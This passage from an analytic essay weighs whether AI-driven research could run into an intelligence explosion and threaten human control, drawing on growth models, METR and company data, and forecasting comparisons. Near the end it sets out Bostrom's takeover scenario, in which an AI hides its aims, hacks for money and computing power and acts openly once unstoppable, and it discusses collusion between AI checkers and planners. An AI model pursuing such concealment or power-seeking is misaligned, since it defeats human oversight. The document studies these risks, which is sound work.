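The growth equation can set dA/dt to a power of A or to A·log A. With A·log A, the growth rate rises by the same amount each time A doubles, so the doublings take roughly a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date. Ord thinks this equation is plausible if each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number grows, for example by learning from the others' results.

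The other, more important choice is to treat improvement as continuous. An AI system cannot help build its successor until it exists, so improvement happens in steps. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. Suppose it is always three months, and each system's ability is the square of the last one's: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. That is far faster than exponential growth, but only four generations fit into a year and each adds a finite amount, so ability is finite on every date. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, even a minute.

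Ord's singularity theorem sets out what it would take to get a singularity from a loop that works in steps:

- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Generations of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year meet it, because they add up to one year, and generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year do not.
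- Ability must eventually pass every level, even if each generation adds less than the last. This is the boundlessness condition.

A loop needs to meet both. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that does. In it, AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of chips, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run on chips that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. The whole series of doublings, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, takes four years. Ord does not expect this to happen, because each new generation of chips has taken more labour and money than the last, and new manufacturing methods take time to set up.

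Ord compares two extreme loops to show that a singularity has little to do with speed. In the first, the nth generation takes time proportional to 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the generation time shrinks very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. If A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year, then after just over two years A has more than 600 digits in the first loop and is about 3 in the second. Yet only the second loop has a singularity, about a hundred years after it starts.

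Generation time is also a problem for the 17-month calculation. The last doubling takes about half a month, but Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep to the schedule, companies would have to improve models without retraining them from scratch, train them much faster, or achieve several doublings in one generation. Chan and colleagues mention the first two as possibilities but say it is unclear how much they can help.

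### Why an explosion would end in a plateau

Ord doubts that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but this improves only a small part of what makes a good researcher, so the gains would soon run out. Improving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

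He thinks an explosion might go through several phases. It starts from today's exponential growth, driven by human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, which makes progress faster than exponential. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and growth slows.

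An intelligence explosion could stop short of the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Neural network designs might run out of improvements long before that, or the training data might lack information about some subjects. Ord thinks people sometimes overlook this when they describe an explosion as producing an almost perfect reasoner. The resulting systems could be far better than people at programming but only slightly better at politics, which would change the danger considerably.

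### What the curve measures

All of this depends on what A is chosen to measure. As with chess ratings, using a logarithmic scale can turn an exponential curve into a straight line. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the measure, because if a quantity grows without limit as a certain date approaches, so does its logarithm.

Some measures can still reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose you measure an AI system by the average number of tasks it completes for each one it gets wrong. That number is 9 at 90% reliability, 99 at 99%, and 999 at 99.9%. At 100% it is infinite, but the system has only become perfect at one kind of task. Ord gives the same warning about METR's widely used time horizon, which estimates how long a task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes people. A system with an infinite time horizon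 would never fail at tasks like those in the test, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which the abilities that improve algorithms accelerate but the broader abilities that matter to the economy do not, much like Chalmers's correlation obstacle. They think this could happen if progress is fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check. A company's training costs could then fall sharply while its systems got only a little better at running a business or planning a war.

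Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove whether a singularity is coming. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks like the start of one. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity on any date.

### Speeds that would matter for control

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Whether that would happen matters little for human control, because the dangerous speeds are all finite. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, and progress otherwise followed its usual curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

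This speed matters relative to how fast people can respond. If a government takes two years to pass a law, AI makes 20 years' worth of progress in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the challenges to arrive on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". AI could help officials draft and analyse laws faster, but some of the delay is deliberate. Anthropic notes, for example, that more intelligence cannot bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution.

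How long the fast phase lasts matters as much as how fast it is. A tenfold speed-up that hits a ceiling after a month produces ten months of progress, which people might cope with much as they coped with the progress of 2026. If the speed-up lasts two years, it produces twenty years of progress.

Generation time also matters in practice because it affects how long people have to test each system and how far each one is ahead of the last. Suppose that ten years of progress arrive in one year. With a new generation every month, each would bring ten months of progress, and people would have 30 days to test it. With a new generation every six months, people would have half a year to test each one, but each would bring five years of progress. Smaller steps make it more likely that a problem first appears in a system weak enough to correct, provided that 30 days is long enough to find it. A compulsory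 wait between generations would give testers more time and rule out a singularity, but developers could still make each step larger, so the wait would do much less for control without a limit on step size.

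## Whether AI research now feeds on itself strongly enough

Researchers need measured values to forecast anything with the growth equation, and they had few before 2026. They now have figures on how much AI research is done by AI systems, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and whether progress has sped up. The most direct figures come from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders can check very little of them.

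### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged (approved and added to its software). The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

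Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do. A better measure for premise 1 is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude does with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolates Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. But five months is a short period to extrapolate from, and companies probably hand over the easiest work first.

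Anthropic has also tested particular research skills:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the code that trains a small model | 3 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) | Anthropic sets the goal and the measure in advance |
| Complete the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model judges success |
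| Suggest a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025 model) | 64% (April 2026 model) | Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code in the first test four times faster, so Claude is already far better than people at this kind of task. The third test is more relevant to whether AI could direct research, but it is the weakest because it covers only 129 moments, for a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and because a second Claude model picked the winner.

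In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

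Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which the company published days after filing to go public. A company preparing to sell shares benefits from looking productive. Still, the direction is the same in every test, and premise 1 now looks close to true for research tasks with a clear goal. It looks much less secure for choosing the goals, where Anthropic itself says large gaps remain.

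### From more code to faster research

When AI lets researchers produce eight times as much code, their research output grows by less than that. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the gain for researchers who used to spend half their time coding, assuming AI helps with nothing else. Under a standard economic model, their total output is multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive.

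The result stays between about 2.7 and 3.1 whether extra code is a good or poor substitute for other work, such as planning experiments. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, and could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding more than 20 times faster. That would have freed a great deal of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold gain in speed would be enough.

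The estimate is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Claude needs 1.83 times as many lines as a human for the same task, the middle of that range, researchers are only about twice as productive. They may also be writing programs that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on researchers being about 2.5 times as productive, and says that others at METR disagree.

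Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them is a poor alternative. In METR's trial, open-source developers using the AI tools of early 2025 thought they were about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, but it could not determine by how much from its follow-up, partly because it had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part.

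This makes it hard to take Anthropic's staff poll at face value. In March 2026, 130 research staff compared their output with Claude to what they would have produced without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a real fourfold speed-up very unlikely. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report had already found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

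Even an accurate estimate of how much faster researchers work would overstate how much faster research progresses, since experiments also need chips. Kwa cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed grows with researcher speed to the power 0.55. By that rule, researchers who work 2.5 times as fast would make research about 1.7 times as fast. This fits what Anthropic said in its August risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), which was that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

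### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb provided the best-known evidence of diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the rate of progress in several fields by the number of researchers. They found that progress per researcher halves about every 13 years in the US economy as a whole.

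Their figures for computer chips are often cited against an explosion, for example by Thorstad, but they also give a high r. Research effort rose eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, and progress had depended on nothing else, this would have been more than enough for an explosion, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

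Progress in chips also depended on other things, though, including ever better computers for designing them. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for AI software have the same problem, since growing compute may bias them upward. The estimates also have wide intervals.

To see how the bias arises, suppose that AI software improves by three doublings while the number of researchers doubles twice. If researchers were the only cause, r would be 3/2, or 1.5. Now suppose that computing power for experiments doubled six times over the same period and mattered as much as researchers. The average input then doubled four times, so each doubling of both inputs produced only 0.75 of a doubling in software. In a software-driven explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed and only the number of researchers grows. Since researchers account for half of the input, the relevant r is half of 0.75, or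 about 0.38. The same data can therefore give an r well above or well below 1, depending on how much of the progress is attributed to chips.

Companies added staff and chips at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. This makes Chan and colleagues' average of 1.39 uncertain, and I would not put much weight on it being above 1.

### Whether chips hold researchers back

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the mix of staff and computing power changed as one became cheaper relative to the other. If companies readily switch to whichever input gets cheaper, each can probably replace the other, whereas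 a nearly fixed mix suggests that companies probably need both.

The two versions of the calculation give opposite answers. The first counts all research computing alike and finds that researchers and chips can easily replace each other, so a huge automated workforce could make up for a fixed stock of chips. The second counts how many experiments a company could run on models close in size to its best ones, and finds that researchers and chips can hardly replace each other, so chips would become a bottleneck almost immediately.

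Which version is right depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. Companies test many ideas on small models first, which favours the first version. Anthropic's supervision experiment is one piece of evidence for the second, because the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The data cover only four companies and rely on rough estimates of their spending, so they are too limited to show which version is right.

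Each answer could also be right for different parts of the work. AI might find large savings in the parts where small experiments are enough, then be held back by the parts that need larger ones. The result would look like Cunningham and colleagues' growth spurt, a real acceleration that stops after a few doublings.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring progress directly avoids some of these difficulties, because the measurement includes the effect of existing bottlenecks. METR made the most thorough attempt between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR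 free use of its models but did not pay it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

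That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores are too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

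METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI added the other 0.8. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

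The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the speedup. Anthropic's scores sped up in a similar way only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same amount, and Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later.

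This explanation accounts for the timing better than METR's public evidence does. Epoch AI likewise found that an earlier acceleration across the industry coincided with reasoning models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, but on that test models get only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may reward the new training methods less. A late start on reasoning would explain only one acceleration, however, so another at Anthropic would need a different explanation.

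Part of the rise may also come from a jump to a larger model. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This fits the data quite well. It would still leave an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's headline figure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers need to judge premise 2. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot verify this without the redacted evidence.

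The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public statement that AI had not yet sped up research "by a factor of 2" with the private version, which added that a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

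### What a doubled pace would require of researchers

Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and argues that if AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only software improvement speeds up, it has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour has to speed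 up about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring is far below 10. On Cotra's assumptions, making researchers 2.5 times as fast would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.4. AI improved between spring and autumn, which may explain some of the difference. For the rest, either experiments limit research less than Cotra assumes, or AI contributed less than METR estimates. The staff reports are weak evidence on this question because developers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed.

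### OpenAI's loss curve

Another measurement is pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting unseen text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 to support a proposal for common limits on development.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) gets METR's sevenfold figure by fitting two straight lines to these results, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as far in nine months as it did in five years at the old one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend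 give a factor of between four and ten.

The factor is so large partly because the old rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small.

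*gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that delayed human work could explain the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its problems, applied the backlog of ideas and then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well, the loss would have dropped sharply without any help from AI. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but thinks anyone who credits AI should first rule it out.

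Nobody has done so. A company can apply two years of saved-up ideas only once, so if the backlog explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used them up. If AI is finding the improvements, the fall could continue or get steeper.

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives gw some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the slopes are comparable. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's break, one would expect a similar break at Anthropic, which uses AI heavily.

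Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful, because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

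The broad capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. On December 5, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. They suggested that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use long reasoning to improve an answer. OpenAI's gains came mostly from reasoning at first and more from pretraining later. The two sources of progress could together produce a fairly steady rise in test scores, even though one of them changed abruptly. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its reports. If it is correct, the sevenfold figure describes one part of training, not a sevenfold acceleration of AI.

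### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

All of this evidence is compatible with a loop that speeds up progress without sustaining itself. In September 2026, Naam argued that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

To see what a shortfall of that size would mean, suppose researchers make AI 10% better. In a loop that just sustains itself, the better AI speeds up research enough to bring another 10% gain, and so on. If the loop is five times too weak, the next gain is 2%, then 0.4%, and the total comes to 12.5%. If it is ten times too weak, the total is about 11.1%. Feedback this weak adds at most a quarter to what people would have achieved without it.

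METR's doubled pace does not refute Naam, because it reflects every improvement in AI since the time when it was useless to researchers, while the feedback loop depends on how much the next improvement adds. Similarly, an accountant gains a lot of speed from a calculator but little more from one that is twice as good.

Anthropic's code figures allow a rough check. Kwa reports that code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and eight times in the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's square-root rule and Greenblatt's rule of thumb, research speed therefore rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8 times its old level, or nearly half a doubling in two quarters. If r is about 1, a self-sustaining loop needs research effort to double each time AI software doubles in quality. The loop was then strong enough if the software improved by half a doubling in those two quarters, but about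 five times too weak, in line with Naam, if the software became five times better (2.3 doublings).

So the disagreement depends heavily on how much the software improved and how that improvement is measured. Training costs, test scores and usefulness as a research assistant can lead to different estimates. Naam's range is plausible on some of these measures, but the evidence for it is not strong enough to rule out a stronger feedback loop. The loop's strength can also change as AI takes over more of the work.

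### Proofs and papers

Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly and clearly. Mathematics shows how far AI can go on such tasks. Working with Claude, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it in November 2026. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

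Two months earlier, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is roughly a century of continuous work for a single agent. A mathematician disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves for the method. Large numbers of agents can therefore be very productive on at least some hard problems, which is relevant to Trammell's doubt about how many researchers can usefully work at once.

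These results also weaken the claim that AI can only recombine what people already know. But agents can discard thousands of failed proofs without a person checking them, and few research questions allow this.

The CRUX test gave AI agents the more open-ended job of producing research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. This suggests that agents that can prove famous conjectures still have trouble deciding what is worth studying and judging whether their evidence supports their conclusions. The rejections do not show that the work was worthless, since leading AI conferences also reject most papers by people.

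AI research falls between these two kinds of task. Its results are often easy to score, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. But each score can require an expensive experiment, so progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how quickly AI can improve itself. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki nevertheless thinks a similar burst of discoveries in training methods could come as early as 2027.

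### How far the evidence goes

AI now contributes substantially to AI research. It writes most of Anthropic's code, runs well-defined experiments better than skilled people do, and has probably sped up the company's research noticeably. But Premise 1 is still only partly true, because people choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust.

The case for premise 2 is weaker. Delayed human work could plausibly explain each of the accelerations at Anthropic and OpenAI. AI assistance has the advantage of explaining both at once, but it does not easily explain why the two loss curves differ or why broad capability indexes did not turn upward when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. The estimates of r do not settle the question, because they support different conclusions depending on how much progress is attributed to chips.

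A doubling of speed is also not yet an intelligence explosion. If the pace stays at twice the old one, five years of progress will take two and a half years. If the pace doubles again every year, the same progress will take about a year and a half, and the pace will exceed ten times the old one in early 2029. Cotra warns that if the gains compound even faster, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single measured speedup is consistent with all of these scenarios. A second speedup at Anthropic or OpenAI, after the backlog of human ideas has run out, would be much harder to explain without a strong feedback loop.

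## Whether greater intelligence brings power over people

A strong feedback loop in AI research would produce more intelligent systems, but they would threaten human control only if they could get their way when people opposed them. Premise 3 is that these systems will far exceed people in the abilities that bring power. A system could have all those abilities and still have no power, so the threat depends largely on how quickly it could turn them into power.

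### Prisoners, presidents and gorillas

Intelligence here means skill at working out what is true and what to do, given the same information and time as others. Capability means what a person or system can do with the tools and knowledge it has. Power means being able to bring about results even when others resist. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power more loosely as the ability to modify one's environment. By that definition a bulldozer driver is powerful, even though the driver can't make anyone else do anything.

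A brilliant prisoner has very little power. Intelligence might help the prisoner persuade a guard or find a fault in a lock, but how much it helps depends on the guards and the locks. Missing knowledge can also limit a brilliant mind. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gives the example of Archimedes, who may have been as clever as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity without algebraic notation, detailed observations of the planets and the experiments that prompted the theory.

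Luuk notes that people of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm with little understanding of economics or public health, because they controlled officials, police and budgets. This power lasts only as long as other people obey. An AI system could acquire it if enough people got used to carrying out its decisions, even if it were no more intelligent than they are.

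In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses gorillas to argue that greater intelligence brings power. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human biology has barely changed since long before people could reshape the planet, and that knowledge and tools made the difference. They are right, but gorillas never developed such tools. Human intelligence seems to have been necessary for human power, even though that power took many thousands of years to develop. The comparison therefore supports premise 3 in the long run, but it is a poor guide to how quickly an AI system could gain power, especially since the system would start with most of what people have written down.

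A firm with a million able workers can do things that no genius could do alone. Its power has limits, because workers can quit or report a crime, customers can leave, and courts can intervene. If a company ran a million copies of an AI system about as able as its human staff, it would have the labour of a huge firm, but perhaps no workers who would refuse an order. Even without superintelligence, the extra power would belong to whoever runs the company if the copies obeyed, and could pass to the copies if they shared some aim of their own.

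Sienicki and Sienicki treat capability as only one of the conditions for an AI system to cause a catastrophe by itself. The others include autonomy, access to the outside world, the ability to keep operating, and weak safeguards.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system could get around most of these limits. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Whether anyone gains such a lead depends first on how long an intelligence explosion takes. The leading project will probably finish before any rival has begun if the explosion takes days, but several projects will probably keep pace with one another if it takes decades.

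The 17-month example of accelerating software progress shows how a small lead could grow. If a rival follows the same path but stays three months behind, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's at the start and about 14 times as good by the end of the nine doublings. But these figures measure how many automated researchers each company can run on its chips, not its weapons or money, and the rival might steal the leader's software.

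Bostrom then lists six "superpowers" that would matter most for an AI system: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A system that was very good at improving its own intelligence could use that skill to gain the others. In his illustrative scenario, the system hides its aims at first, gains money and computing power through hacking or trade, and gets people to do the physical work it can't do. It acts openly only when it has technology that people cannot resist, such as advanced nanotechnology.

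An obvious historical objection is that the United States did not take over the world when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom answers that human governments avoid huge gambles and have trouble keeping their own side united, while an AI system might have neither limitation. This is plausible, though the monopoly also gave the United States less power than it seemed to. Nuclear weapons could destroy a Soviet city, but running the Soviet Union would have required the cooperation of millions of people. An AI system that relied on human industry would have the same problem until it could replace the workers.

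The fastest version of Bostrom's argument, in which an explosion takes "minutes, hours, or days", also fits poorly with training runs that take months. A slower explosion could still give one company or country a dangerous lead. People could lose control even if no single system dominated the world, for example if many AI systems ran essential services and nobody could correct or replace them. Premise 3 therefore doesn't depend on a decisive strategic advantage.

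### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their view, the danger is that capable systems gain power until people lose control of them. They think people who expect superintelligence are too pessimistic about limiting the power of capable systems, and so rely on alignment to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit that power, for example by giving each system access only to what its task requires.

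They also doubt that AI will be more intelligent than people in any useful sense, because they think it should be compared with people who use AI themselves. Chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than follow the machine's advice, but they think few important tasks are like chess. Where superhuman speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge of the whole.

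This argument depends on whether people can trust the AI that helps them. A minister might use one AI system to check another's plan for the power grid. If the checker has the same hidden aim as the planner, or misses the same mistakes, the minister is hardly better off than without it. So Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to premise 3 works only if at least some capable systems are reliable, which conflicts with premise 4. They suggest that simpler, more dependable systems could oversee more capable ones. That could work wherever checking a plan is much easier than making one.

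### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think trained people already perform some tasks nearly as well as possible, because chance causes most of the remaining error. If they are right, even a superintelligent strategist would often be wrong about how people would react to its plans.

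The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
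| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 93% of the time. The spring result was also a statistical tie. Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 points ahead for the bot team. The best individual professionals still did slightly better than the best bots in the summer, when four of them beat every bot.

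Bots have done even better in open competition. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In late August, AI agents had held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The winner of a contest with many entrants is often lucky as well as skilled, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between teams.

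A third comparison also shows a tie. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record, scores 68.9 and the best AI systems score 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that answering 50% to every question would score 50 and perfect foresight would score 100.

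But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the statistical adjustment for these differences becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those forecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. It also notes that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so some AI systems may be copying the market. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its criticism of the old human baseline is fair but doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, which uses current professionals.

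AI has therefore caught up, or very nearly caught up, with trained forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if people are already near the limit, so this result does not refute them. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off around zero. If the bots pull well ahead of the professional team on geopolitical questions over the next few seasons, the prediction will have failed. The 31-point gap between superforecasters and a perfect score can't settle this, because nobody knows how much of it comes from chance.

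An AI system that only matched human forecasters in accuracy could still have a large practical advantage. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can forecast thousands of questions at once and update all of them the next morning.

A strategist, however, mostly needs to know what would happen if someone took a particular action, which is harder to predict. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. Identifying cause and effect is harder still. For example, a bad economy may follow an election victory only because the economy was already bad and that helped the winner. To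 study cause and effect, the institute is using a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

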